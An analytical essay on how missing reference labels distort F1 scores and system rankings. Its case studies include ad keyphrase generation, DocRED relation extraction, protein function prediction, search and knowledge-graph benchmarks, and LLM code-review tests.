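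On Ads-XMC, where the evidence for missing labels is strongest, GROOV came last on both test sets. For the few-label listings, 55% of its outputs were on record, against 42% of PUSL's when PUSL was asked for three phrases. But with a single output per listing, GROOV found only 0.56 recorded phrases per listing, while PUSL found 1.04. By the crossing formula for pooled F1, GROOV would overtake PUSL only if the listings averaged fewer than 0.7 recorded phrases, and every listing in the test has at least one.

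Yuan and colleagues also tested two models on two datasets and found that letting the models stop by themselves, instead of making them over-generate, lowered F1@O in three of the four comparisons. For their better model on Stack Exchange questions, it fell from 65.6 to 59.6.

PUSL itself shows a weaker sign of the effect. Extra training made it predict more phrases, and its F1@O fell from 38.54 to 36.47 on eBay listings with few labels but rose from 27.94 to 30.09 on those with many. Zhang and colleagues also report a much larger fall after extra training, from 35.21 to 18.19, but this comparison looks unsound because the lower score comes from listings with about 90 recorded phrases each, while the results given for the original PUSL closely match its average over the whole ordinary test.

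### Did GROOV deserve its win?

GROOV probably scored a high F1 on AmazonCat because its few outputs were unusually precise, at least as measured against the recorded labels. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that its short output happened to match the length of the short reference lists, which inflated its F1, but GROOV's three labels are well short of the lists' 5.5. Multiplying the paper's B@k scores by k gives the number of hits among the first k outputs.

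| System on few-label AmazonCat | Outputs | Hits | Precision | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROOV, asked for 10 | 2.99 | 2.43 | 81% | 0.57 |
| PUSL, asked for 5 | 4.91 | 2.38 | 49% | 0.46 |
| PUSL, asked for 10 | 9.49 | 3.87 | 41% | 0.52 |

GROOV's three outputs contained as many recorded labels as PUSL's first five. When PUSL produced nearly ten labels, they included more recorded labels, but its pooled F1 was still lower than GROOV's.

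Random omission can't account for this. If labels were missing at random, measured precision would equal true precision times the share of correct labels on record. A measured precision of 81% would then mean that at least 81% of the correct labels were on record, so the complete lists would average at most 6.8 labels. By the crossing formula, PUSL's ten outputs overtake GROOV's three only once the complete lists average about eight labels. In that case, GROOV would have won on complete labels too.

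Selective omission could still explain GROOV's win. GROOV may have output the obvious categories that usually get recorded, while PUSL added correct ones that usually don't. PUSL had about 5.6 unrecorded outputs per product. If one in sixteen of these were correct and none of GROOV's unrecorded outputs were, adding the correct ones to the reference set would give PUSL the higher pooled F1. Even if all of GROOV's unrecorded outputs were correct, about one in five of PUSL's would be enough.

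A rate of one in five doesn't seem implausible for product categories, but nobody has measured it. An annotator could probably do so by judging a few hundred of the unrecorded outputs.

### What people thought of the outputs

On the eBay data, where GROOV had lost, Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 listings from each of three groups, generated five phrases per listing with PUSL and One2One, and had people judge whether each phrase was relevant.

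| Group of listings | PUSL, judged relevant | One2One, judged relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, many phrases | 98.0% | 93.8% |
| Popular, few phrases | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| Few interactions, few phrases | 96.1% | 96.0% |

On the few-label eBay test, only about 35% of PUSL's outputs were in the click records when it was set to produce six phrases. The gap between 35% and the judges' figure of well over 90% is too large for the difference between the two samples to matter much. Unless the judges were very lenient, most of the phrases counted as PUSL's errors under F1 were relevant but missing from the click records. This is good evidence that missing labels lower the measured precision of a system that outputs many phrases on eBay. It can't be used to determine whether GROOV's lead on AmazonCat was inflated, because the judges saw neither GROOV's outputs nor any Amazon products.

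The comparison between PUSL and One2One is less favourable to PUSL than the percentages suggest. When asked for five phrases, PUSL produced only about three distinct ones, while One2One filled its quota. For rarely visited listings, 96% relevance therefore means about 2.9 relevant phrases from PUSL and, if its five phrases were all distinct, 4.8 from One2One. The share of outputs judged relevant is just precision with a better reference set, so it gives no credit for the extra phrases. (A separate check of whether buyers actually search for the phrases favoured PUSL.)

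Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, and most of the difference disappeared. For popular listings with few phrases, GPT-4 accepted 92.9% of PUSL's outputs and 90.4% of One2One's, a gap of 2.5 points, compared with 13.7 when people judged. The evidence for trusting GPT-4 was that it had agreed with more than 90% of buyers' clicks. But clicks only provide examples of relevant phrases, so a judge that accepted every phrase would agree with all of them.

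Dey and colleagues show that a model can do well on such a check and still agree poorly with human judges. In their test, Mixtral 8x7B, another general-purpose model, agreed with 90% of clicks. Its agreement with human judges, who also rejected phrases, was only 0.258 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning on human judgements raised this to 0.724.

Human judges make mistakes too. One rejected "thumb grip" for a set of joystick caps, apparently because they thought the term was invented, but buyers do search for it.

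### Later work

No other group seems to have repeated the four-way comparison. The eBay researchers have since worked on related problems. In *Middleman Bias in Advertising* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues aligned suggested phrases with the search engine's relevance test. In *LLMDistill4Ads* (2025), Dey used language-model judgements to train a system that recommends phrases.

The closest thing to a second case is Mishra and colleagues' comparison of their system, GraphEx, with Graphite, an older eBay system. Their figures imply that Graphite output 30% to 65% as many phrases as GraphEx, depending on the product category. Against a reference set of phrases that had recently led buyers to each item, Graphite had 1.84 times GraphEx's precision and 1.62 times its recall, so its F1 would also be higher. But when Mixtral judged the phrases directly, GraphEx had 2 to 3.5 times as many relevant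 phrases as Graphite.

Graphite also had higher recall, so its short output didn't simply raise precision by lowering recall. Selective omission is a more likely cause, because Graphite learned from clicks and the reference set came from clicks too, whereas Mishra and colleagues deliberately built GraphEx without using clicks to link phrases to items. Output length didn't decide the other comparisons either. fastText wrote far more phrases than GraphEx and also scored slightly higher on both precision and recall.

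The count of relevant phrases depends on Mixtral's judgments, which Dey and colleagues later found to agree poorly with people's when they used the same prompt. Some commercial evidence supports GraphEx. After eBay replaced Graphite with GraphEx on one of its sites, Mishra and colleagues credited GraphEx with an 8.3% increase in advertising revenue. But this was a before-and-after analysis, and GraphEx also favours heavily searched phrases, which could raise revenue even if the number of relevant phrases it suggested was no higher than Graphite's.

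## What happens to scores when the missing labels are added?

Adding the missing labels can raise or lower a system's F1. When researchers nearly tripled the labels in DocRED, a collection of facts from Wikipedia passages, one leading system's F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The old labels had inflated its score because they included most of its correct predictions but only about a third of the true facts.

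Adding the missing labels raises a system's F1 only if the share of them it had already output is greater than half its old F1, the same rule that applies to extra outputs. A system that scores 0.64 gains if it had already output more than 32% of the added labels and loses if it had output fewer. If the labels were missing at random, adding them would normally raise the system's score.

### How researchers relabelled DocRED

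A system tested on DocRED reads a passage and outputs facts such as "Max Martin produced the song *I Knew You Were Trouble*". DocRED has 96 types of relation, and each passage has about 20 entities such as people, places and dates, so there are roughly 38,000 possible facts per passage. DocRED's makers took proposed facts from the public database Wikidata and from an extraction model, then asked annotators to delete the wrong ones and add any that were missing, rather than check every possible fact.

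Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, had two experts label 96 of DocRED's passages from scratch. The experts listed 3,308 facts, compared with 1,214 in DocRED, and the original annotators had added only 47 of those 1,214. Those 47 tended to be easier to spot than the facts still missing. Both entities appeared in the same sentence in 45% of them, compared with about 20% of the missing facts.

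In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) relabelled far more passages (4,053), using better models to propose facts. They divided the passages into four parts, trained three leading extraction models on three of the parts, and collected the models' confident predictions for the fourth. They repeated this until every passage had proposals. Two people then checked each proposed fact against the passage, and a third settled disagreements. The 1,000 passages reserved for testing and tuning went through a second round. The team then added facts that follow logically, such as the reverse of a sibling relation.

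The result, called Re-DocRED, raised the average number of labelled facts per passage from 12.3 to 34.7 in the 1,000 evaluation passages. Human checks added 15.7 and logical rules added 6.7. For example, the old labels named Max Martin as a producer of *I Knew You Were Trouble* but left out Shellback, the other producer the passage mentions. The old labels had covered about 35% of the facts, close to the 37% in Huang's smaller sample.

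Re-DocRED is probably still incomplete. Annotators accepted 79% of the proposals in the first round and only 43% in the second, but the second round still added six facts per passage. If none of the three models proposed a fact, it could be added only through the logical rules.

Tan and colleagues argue that labelling from scratch is also less accurate. They checked the 96 passages and judged 293 of the 2,057 facts that Huang's experts had added to be wrong, compared with 76 of 2,067 in their own version. The comparison isn't neutral, because they were judging their own labels too, but some of the errors are clear. In a passage about a school, the experts had mistaken the years that former pupils attended for their dates of birth and death, so the author Sue Townsend was labelled as having died four years after she was born.

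### Why the score fell

The system whose score fell from 0.64 to 0.48 is KD-DocRE, an extraction model that Tan had helped build. It was trained on the old labels, and Tan and colleagues report its precision and recall on both the old and the fuller labels. Multiplying recall by the number of reference facts per passage gives the hits per passage, and dividing the hits by precision gives the outputs per passage.

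| KD-DocRE, trained on the old labels | Scored on the old labels | Scored on the fuller labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference facts per passage | 12.3 | 34.7 |
| Precision | 64.62% | 92.08% |
| Recall | 63.53% | 32.07% |
| F1 | 64.07% | 47.57% |
| Hits per passage (calculated) | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| Outputs per passage (calculated) | 12.1 | 12.1 |

Both calculations give 12.1 outputs, which is reassuring, since they start from different scores and may use slightly different sets of passages.

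KD-DocRE was therefore a sparse predictor whose outputs were usually correct. It output 12 facts per passage, of which 11 were correct, and missed another 23 or 24 facts. The old labels contained about 70% of its correct outputs, compared with 35% of all the facts. The 70% is well above the 52% at which absolute inflation begins for a system with these counts. Relabelling added 22.4 facts per passage, and KD-DocRE had output only 3.3 of them, or 15%, so its F1 had to fall.

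Selective omission accounts for all of this inflation. If the old labels had been a random 35% of the facts, KD-DocRE would have scored about 0.32 on them, half its actual score.

The same thing happened to other models. Huang and colleagues scored five models, all trained on DocRED, on both versions of their 96 passages. Their figures imply that 74% to 75% of each model's correct outputs were already in the original labels, again about twice the share of all facts that were. F1 fell by 14 to 19 points when the missing labels were added. These results are a useful check on the KD-DocRE result, because KD-DocRE was one of the three models that proposed facts for Re-DocRED, whereas no model proposed any of the facts that Huang's experts added.

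Huang and colleagues emphasise popularity in explaining why the models' correct outputs were so much more likely to be on record. DocRED had recorded 42% of the facts with common relation types and 32% of the rest, and the models were almost twice as likely to extract a fact if its relation type was common. But together these two differences would raise the share on record only from 37% to about 38%, far short of 74%. The popularity of the people and places involved matters too, though it's hard to say how much.

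A likelier explanation is that the models learned in more detail which facts DocRED records and which it omits. For example, DocRED records that a detective in the television series *Law & Order* is present in the work, but not the reverse, that the work has this character. The reverse relation is also much rarer in Wikidata, where most of the surviving proposals came from. A model trained on many such passages would learn to output one direction and omit the other, and would score higher against the old labels as a result.

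### A more prolific version of the same model

Tan and colleagues also trained a version of KD-DocRE that predicts more relations. Standard training uses every pair of entities without a recorded relation as an example of "no relation", which teaches the model to reject facts that are true but unrecorded. For this version, they kept only a random 10% of these negative examples. On the fuller labels, it had a precision of 77.96% and a recall of 51.97%. Its F1 was 62.37, almost 15 points higher than the standard version's.

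| Trained on the old labels with | Outputs per passage | Correct outputs | F1 on the fuller labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative examples | 12.1 | 11.1 | 47.57 |
| 10% of negative examples | 23.1 | 18.0 | 62.37 |

The paper doesn't give the prolific version's score on the old labels, but it was very probably lower than the standard version's 64.07. With 23.1 outputs per passage, the prolific version would need 11.3 hits to match that score. There were only 12.3 old labels per passage, so it would need a recall of 92%, compared with the standard version's 64%. If it kept all of the standard version's correct outputs, and the old labels included its additional correct outputs as often as the other facts the standard version missed, it would have had about 9.1 hits and an F1 of 52.

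This is probably the clearest case of an F1 ranking that flips when researchers add the missing labels, although one of the four scores is an estimate. On the old labels, the sparse standard version would have scored well above the other version, even though it found 11 correct facts per passage and the other found 18. A developer using those scores to choose between the two training methods would have kept the standard one.

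Random omission would not have reversed this ranking. The crossing formula has the sparse version outscoring the prolific one only with fewer than six reference facts per passage, and DocRED had twice that many. The sparse version scores higher on the old labels because it outputs the kind of fact that DocRED tends to record.

When the team trained KD-DocRE on the fuller labels, with all the negative examples, it output about 27 facts per passage and scored 78.28. So testing on fuller labels lowers the score of a model trained on the old ones, but raises it if the model is also trained on the fuller labels. The paper's headline improvement of around 13 F1 points compares models trained and tested on the old labels with models trained and tested on the fuller ones, so it doesn't measure how the old test labels alone affected scores.

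### Removing labels at random

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of removing labels instead of adding them. They used Re-TACRED, a corrected dataset in which each example is a single sentence with one pair of entities. They replaced 30% of the positive labels with "no relation" and retrained a standard model. Its F1 fell from 90.90 to 68.52.

Because they removed labels from the training data as well as the test data, the fall isn't purely a scoring effect. The paper doesn't say how they picked the 30%. If they chose at random, scoring the original model's outputs against the remaining 70% of labels would give an F1 of about 0.75 and leave recall at 91%. But the retrained model's recall was only 72%, so it was worse at finding even the labels that were left.

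Its precision and recall imply that it output about 24% fewer relations than the original model. On the complete labels, it would have scored about 0.81. By this estimate, roughly 10 points of the fall came from the model being worse and 13 from missing test labels.

Removing the labels mainly hurt the model's ability to decide whether a relation exists. When it only had to name the relation for pairs known to have one, removing the labels lowered its score by 0.3 points. The model could still distinguish an employer from a birthplace, but it had learned to predict "no relation" too often. This supports the argument that short label lists train models to be sparse, here in a system that classifies pairs and has no stop token to learn.

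A researcher can't guess the size or even the direction of the error from the labelled share. Gaps in Re-TACRED's test labels lowered the measured score, while much larger gaps in DocRED's raised it.

### Do F1 rankings survive?

Tan and colleagues tested four extraction models on DocRED and Re-DocRED, and the models kept their order.

| Model | F1 on DocRED | F1 on Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| KD-DocRE | 64.07 | 78.28 |
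| DocuNet | 63.64 | 77.87 |
| ATLOP | 63.20 | 77.56 |
| JEREX | 59.01 | 72.57 |

When the team first gave each model extra training on automatically labelled passages, ATLOP moved ahead of DocuNet, but the order was again the same on both datasets. This is encouraging for anyone who used DocRED to choose a training method, but it is weaker evidence about the scoring. The team retrained every model for the second column, so the table compares two different sets of outputs and doesn't show whether the old labels ranked the first set correctly.

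Re-DocRED may also be biased towards the top three models, because they proposed facts for it and JEREX did not. The gap between JEREX and the next model grew from 4.2 points to 5.0, which may reflect this bias or chance.

The five models Huang and colleagues tested give a cleaner comparison because only the labels changed, not the models' outputs. The output counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall and rounded to the nearest ten.

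| Model | Outputs on 96 passages | F1, old labels | F1, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocuNet | 1,090 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| ATLOP | 1,080 | 62.5 | 44.5 |
| SSAN | 1,180 | 62.2 | 44.4 |
| GAIN | 1,150 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| BiLSTM | 1,130 | 48.4 | 33.9 |

DocuNet dropped from first to third, but only 0.4 points separate the top three on the new labels, which is close to a tie on 96 passages. The larger differences between models remained. However, the models all output about the same number of facts, with the highest and lowest counts differing by less than a tenth. This test could hardly have detected F1 favouring a sparse system, because it included no system much sparser than the others.

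Biologists have a similar problem with proteins, whose known functions are a partial list that grows as laboratories run more experiments. Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, worked out how F1 changes as the list grows. If a system finds the new functions as often as it found the old ones, the change in F1 is

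F1 · ρ · (2 · recall − F1) / (2 · recall + F1 · ρ),

where ρ is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. This is never negative, which matches the result for random omission. They consider it more realistic that systems do worse on new functions, having learned from the old ones. In simulations with 50 old and 50 new functions, they halved the recall on the new ones, and F1 then changed much less.

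A small average change can still matter for sparse systems. If recall on the new labels is half of what it was on the old ones, the rule at the start of this section says that F1 rises when recall is greater than F1 and falls when it is smaller. F1 always lies between precision and recall. So the added labels raise the scores of systems with higher recall than precision, which tend to be prolific, and lower the scores of systems with higher precision than recall. Some of these changes cancel out in an average over systems, but they all move the ranking in the same direction. (KD-DocRE's recall on the new facts was less than a quarter of its recall on the old ones.)

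Jiang and colleagues conclude from real data that incomplete annotations can significantly affect accuracy estimates, but that large-scale evaluations in their field are "almost surprisingly reliable". They simulated the whole process of predicting functions, scoring the predictions, and rescoring them after more annotations had come in. That makes theirs the most reassuring of the studies that use F1, though they also used another metric. But they found that the effect depends on the prediction method and on how the function labels relate to one another, so the conclusion may not carry over to product search or DocRED.

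The new annotations aren't a random sample of functions. *A critical assessment of Mus musculus gene function prediction*, which compares systems that predict what mouse genes do, reports that they performed markedly differently on newly annotated genes than on genes held out from the existing records. Half of the new annotations came from similarities in sequence or structure, compared with 9% of the held-out ones.

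### Rankings in document search and knowledge graphs

Most research on how incomplete labels affect the ranking of systems comes from document search, which uses ranking metrics rather than F1. These metrics score how near the top of a list a system places the right items, and search systems usually return lists of about the same length. These studies therefore can't show whether missing labels favour sparse output, but they do show how much missing labels can reorder systems for other reasons.

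At TREC, a series of search evaluations, assessors judge only the documents that participating systems rank near the top, and the scorer treats all other documents as irrelevant. *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) found that this method appeared to compare systems reliably but overestimated their recall. Omitting relevant documents at random would not have changed recall, so the systems must have been less likely to find the relevant documents that went unjudged.

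In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, Buckley and Voorhees (2004) randomly removed judgements from three TREC collections in steps until 1% remained. The collections had 124, 77 and 73 sets of search results to rank, respectively. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They treat two rankings as equivalent if tau is above 0.9 and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8.

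Rankings by three standard metrics were not robust when most of the judgements were missing. For one of these metrics, the precision of the first ten results, random removal lowers every system's expected score by the same factor, so any change of order must be due to chance. Chance matters more as fewer judgements remain. With only 5% left, between 26% and 40% of the search topics had a single relevant document. A new metric, bpref, did better by ignoring unjudged documents and checking whether a system placed relevant documents above ones that assessors had rejected. Its tau stayed above 0.9 until half of the judgements were gone in the least stable collection, and until three quarters were gone in another.

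Buckley and Voorhees excluded every set of results with fewer than 95% of the maximum number of documents, because bpref depends on how many documents a system returns. This removed 31 sets across the three collections. The exclusion makes sense for their purpose, but it means the best-known study of incomplete judgements includes no sparse systems.

Studies that add real missing labels have found much larger changes. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, and a system has to fill in a missing entity, such as a person's profession. In *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) took 1,023 test facts from a popular benchmark and collected the top ten answers from each of six systems. After annotators checked these answers, there were 2,738 correct facts.

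They then ranked 13 systems by mean reciprocal rank, which gives an answer 1 point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The tau between the old and new rankings was −0.23, so the old ranking was no use for predicting the new one. The system that had led the original benchmark came eighth, the fourth came last and the twelfth came fourth. Averaging by question instead of by answer improved the agreement, but the reported figures imply a tau of only about 0.18.

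Output length did not cause the former leader to fall behind the system that rose to fourth, because both were scored on their top ten answers. On the old labels, about 6.3% of the former leader's answers counted as correct, against 5.8% of the other system's. On the new labels, the figures were 11.8% and 12.5%. Selective omission can therefore reverse the order of two systems that output equally long lists, although these two were close to begin with.

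Some of the reshuffling has other causes. Before any labels were added, the ranking on the 1,023 sampled facts already differed from the ranking on the full benchmark, with a tau of only 0.79. The added facts are also all answers that at least one of the six contributing systems had placed in its top ten, which may have helped those six against the other seven. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, by Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, describes this bias in document search, where the method is unfair to systems that didn't contribute documents for judging. Zhou and colleagues identify the 13 systems only by letters, so readers can't check which ones gained.

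*Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) examines MS MARCO, a search benchmark in which 94% of the development queries have a single passage marked as relevant. For 500 queries, crowd workers compared that passage with the top results of 12 systems, two passages at a time, and the winner became the new label. The researchers then ranked 16 systems by mean reciprocal rank on each set of labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.65. The system ranked first on the original labels fell to seventh on the new ones, and the system ranked third rose to first.

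This study replaces labels instead of adding to them, so it mainly tests whether MS MARCO marks the best passage rather than whether it marks enough passages. Arabzadeh and colleagues also put the workers' error rate at roughly a third. Still, the old labels look poor, because a hypothetical system that always ranked the originally marked passage first would score 1 on the old labels but only 0.33 on the new ones, below 12 of the 16 real systems.

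Most of the changes in rank were among the ten leading systems, which had scored between 0.34 and 0.40 before relabelling. The six that had scored below 0.30 remained the bottom six.

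## Do tests of current language models reward sparse output?

Some tests reward sparse output, but not reliably. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 automated code reviewers, and the one that wrote the fewest comments had the highest F1. However, the next four sparsest had the four lowest scores. The winner's lead is also so small that if the reference set lacked a random 1% or so of the real defects, the runner-up would have the highest F1 on a complete set.

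### Why old review comments leave out defects

Before programmers merge a proposed change (a "pull request" on GitHub) into a shared codebase, a colleague usually reads it and comments on anything that needs fixing. Language models can write such comments too. To score the models' comments, researchers often use human reviewers' comments on old pull requests as the reference set. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered 99 papers in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* and found that nearly 60% of the datasets from the language-model era concern this stage of review.

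Reviewers don't try to list every defect. They have limited time, comment on what they notice, and may let a small problem pass to get the change merged. A bug they miss may surface months later or never. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both look for missed bugs with SZZ, an algorithm that traces the lines repaired in a later bug fix back to the change that introduced them. SZZ can only find bugs that somebody has since fixed.

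Zhang, Yu and colleagues tried to fill the gaps. They started with 391 comments from human reviewers on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages, then had six language models review the same changes. Eighty software engineers checked 2,145 of the models' comments, with two engineers judging each one and a team of six settling disagreements. They accepted 1,114 comments that the human reviewers had not made, which brought the total to 1,505. The human comments had therefore covered at most 26% of the defects. ("Defect" is a broad term here, since 626 of the 1,505 comments are about readability or maintainability.)

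The longer list probably still has large gaps. Of the 391 issues that humans had raised, the six models together found only 31. Of the 1,145 defects that models found, 1,027 were each reported by only one model, an average of about 170 per model. A seventh model would probably add many more, although some of the 1,027 may be duplicates that the team's software failed to merge.

### How fragile is the sparse system's lead?

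Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first, running as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where the model decides which files to read. GLM-4.7 came second and saw only the changed code and the pull request's title and description, a setup the team calls "no context". The table's comment and hit counts are calculated from the reported scores. The last two columns show each system's estimated F1 on a complete reference set, assuming the current set is missing 20% or 50% of the real defects at random.

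| System | Comments | Hits | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if 20% missing | F1 if 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 381 | 152 | 39.90 | 10.10 | 16.12 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| GLM-4.7, no context | 3,670 | 415 | 11.30 | 27.57 | 16.03 | 18.7 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no context | 7,410 | 645 | 8.70 | 42.86 | 14.46 | 17.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen-480B-Coder, agent | 430 | 66 | 15.30 | 4.39 | 6.82 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

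With one fewer hit, the Claude agent would have scored 16.01 and come second. The models' output also varies from run to run, so its first place is very weak evidence that it is better at the task than GLM-4.7.

The agent's lead over the same model without context is larger but still fragile. By the crossing formula, the model without context would move ahead if more than about 16% of the real defects are missing from the labels, which is roughly 280 on top of the 1,505 labeled. GLM-4.7 would overtake the agent if about 1% are missing, or 17 defects. If half are missing, 12 of the other 19 systems would beat the agent. The agent falls behind because its recall is only 10.1%, which would keep its F1 from exceeding 18.4 even if every comment it wrote were correct.

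These figures assume that all 1,505 labels are correct, that the language model that matched comments to labels made no mistakes, and that omissions were random. The last assumption is the weakest, because the engineers could only accept defects that a human reviewer or one of the six models had already described. All five tested models were among those six, and Claude Code was one of the two tools that generated the comments. A tested system could therefore get credit for repeating what it had written while the team was building the reference set. This may have helped the Claude agent, but the other four agents had the same advantage and still came last. The other tool was an internal review system, which may have favoured the non-agent setups, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

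The ranking looks fragile even without assuming random omission. Claude without context wrote about 6,770 comments that matched nothing in the reference set, and the agent wrote about 230. Suppose none of the agent's unmatched comments were valid. Then adding the valid ones from the other system would put it ahead if there were just 58 of them, fewer than 1%. If all of the agent's unmatched comments were valid, about 10% would be enough. (Both calculations count each valid comment as a separate defect.)

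At least a tenth of the unmatched comments from Claude without context were probably valid. The engineers accepted about half of the comments they checked when building the reference set, though those came partly from different tools and prompts. They also checked only 2,145 comments in total, while Claude without context produced more than three times as many in the test. Someone would need to judge a sample of the unmatched comments to find out how many were valid.

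The agent's lead also depends on how strictly the team matches comments. In the main scores, a comment counts as a match only if it refers to the right lines and makes the same point as the reference comment. If only the lines have to match, the agent comes tenth with an F1 of 21.0, and the leader scores 30.0. Some of the comments that pass only the looser test may be valid observations about the same code, and others are probably wrong.

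Sparse output alone isn't enough to score well. The other four agents wrote about as little as the Claude agent, but their precision was only 10% to 15% and their recall 3% to 5%. GPT-5.2 scored 12.19 without context and 4.59 as an agent.

All five agents were sparse at least partly because of their instructions, which were to leave out style preferences, uncertain issues and problems that predated the change, and to have a second agent verify each finding. The other systems were explicitly instructed to comment on maintainability and readability, and such comments make up 42% of the reference set. The test therefore compares instructions as much as it compares models or ways of finding context.

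### Raw comments and planted errors

Other code review tests don't show a clear reward for sparse output. Zheng and colleagues built 2,269 tasks from pull requests that went through several rounds of review, with an average of 2.4 defects each. Their reference set includes only defects the reviewers raised. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall (0.63) and the highest F1 (0.55). Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max, which the team describes as conservative, had recalls of about 0.35 and F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.36.

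These two models also had the lowest precision, so they are poor examples of the trade-off that could favour a sparse system. The models could read the reviewers' discussion up to that point, which probably steered them towards the recorded defects.

Four programmers then sorted the models' false positives by cause. They attributed 27.8% to "over-reviewing", where a model presents an optional suggestion or a speculative concern as a defect. But their list of causes has no category for real defects that the reviewers missed, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the supposed false positives were correct.

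Zeng and colleagues also take their labels from past discussions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the requested changes from each pull request three times, and kept only the pull requests where all three attempts agreed. This should make the labels record the reviewers' requests more faithfully, but they still omit any defect that nobody discussed.

Reference labels can be incomplete even when researchers plant the errors themselves, because the material may contain other errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 and may well have made mistakes of its own. The scoring counted correct reports of those mistakes as false positives. Song acknowledges this and did not check the false positives by hand.

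Even so, the sparsest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 of only 24.0, because its precision was the highest at 35.1% but its recall was just 20.0%. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3, with a precision of 28.6% and a recall of 38.4%. Giving credit for the unplanted errors would probably widen GPT-5.4's lead, because it reported more than twice as many problems as Gemini.

### What do the unmatched findings turn out to be?

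In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in a reference set of 136 expert-labelled issues from 50 pull requests. They grouped the unmatched comments of 20 review tools and found 41 concerns that at least three independent families of tools had raised. They inspected the largest groups and found that many were real bugs, including an off-by-one error that ten tools had reported. Others were minor points that the experts may have left out on purpose. If all 41 were valid, the reference set would contain at most 77% of the valid issues. Further rounds of expert labelling also kept finding new issues, with no sign of levelling off.

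They conclude that such gaps make precision look too low and recall too high. The claim about recall doesn't hold for every tool. Adding the 41 concerns would raise a tool's recall if it had found a larger share of them than of the original 136. (Most of the team works for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two members work for companies whose tools it tests.)

The most thorough check, *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), tests newer models on the harder task of finding the bugs in a whole codebase. It uses snapshots of 20 codebases from January 2025. Its reference set is the 2,457 bugs in those snapshots that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. In the main comparison, which divided each codebase among many separate sessions, no model had a precision above 8.1%.

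The team then took 100 findings from each of nine models and asked a panel of language models to demonstrate each bug by running the code. The panel confirmed 84% of the findings outside the reference set. The team also graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings that neither side judged inconclusive. Most of the apparent false positives were therefore real bugs. But missing labels don't account for all the differences in precision. The panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the findings from three of the four models with the lowest precision, compared with 89% to 95% for the other models.

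Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of incoming fixes that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the snapshot bugs within five to ten years. If those are the bugs that matter, the reference set holds only 26% to 47% of them, and even a perfect bug finder scored against it would have a precision in that range.

This is low enough to change which model ranks first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 5,019 findings and an F1 of 10.5, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, with 8,285 findings and an F1 of 10.2. If labels are missing at random, the two models' precision and recall imply that GPT-5.6 Sol would have the higher F1 on complete labels if the labelled share is below about 69%.

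It is more plausible here than in most tests that labels are missing at random, at least for bugs that maintainers will eventually fix, because the models were no more likely to find bugs fixed early than bugs fixed late. However, the 0.3-point gap between the two systems is small enough to be chance, since the team ran each system only once. The result suggests, but doesn't establish, that missing labels gave the sparser system first place.

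Much sparser systems did badly on the same test. When GPT-5.6 Luna searched each codebase in a single session, it reported 65 bugs, with a precision of 32.3% and an F1 of 1.7. When the team split the work into many small sessions, the model reported 2,774 bugs and its F1 rose to 7.3, even though precision fell to 7.0%. The single-session system had a lower F1 despite its higher precision because it found so few of the recorded bugs.

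Unmatched findings are not always so reliable. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed their hidden tests. The researchers ran the flagged programs and reference solutions on the inputs named in the model's findings. The outputs differed in two cases and matched in nine, and the other nine findings gave no usable input. A matching output doesn't prove that a finding is wrong, and 20 cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the result is much weaker than the 84% in the bug-finding test.

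Some researchers change the scoring instead. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) reports how many known findings each reviewer recovers but not precision, because a comment outside the reference set may still be valid. This removes the penalty for all extra comments, including wrong ones, so it favours prolific reviewers. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026), which covers security audits, compares findings with the issue list from an auditing contest and also credits real problems outside the list. However, its precision figure counts plausible but unconfirmed observations as correct, so it could be too high.

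### When fewer comments are better

High precision can be a merit. Claude without context wrote an average of 37 comments per pull request in AACR-Bench, about three of which matched a known defect. The agent wrote about two, with an average of 0.76 matches. Even if many of the 37 comments are technically valid, a developer may prefer the agent's two. The agent's instructions include a warning that false positives "erode trust and waste reviewer time".

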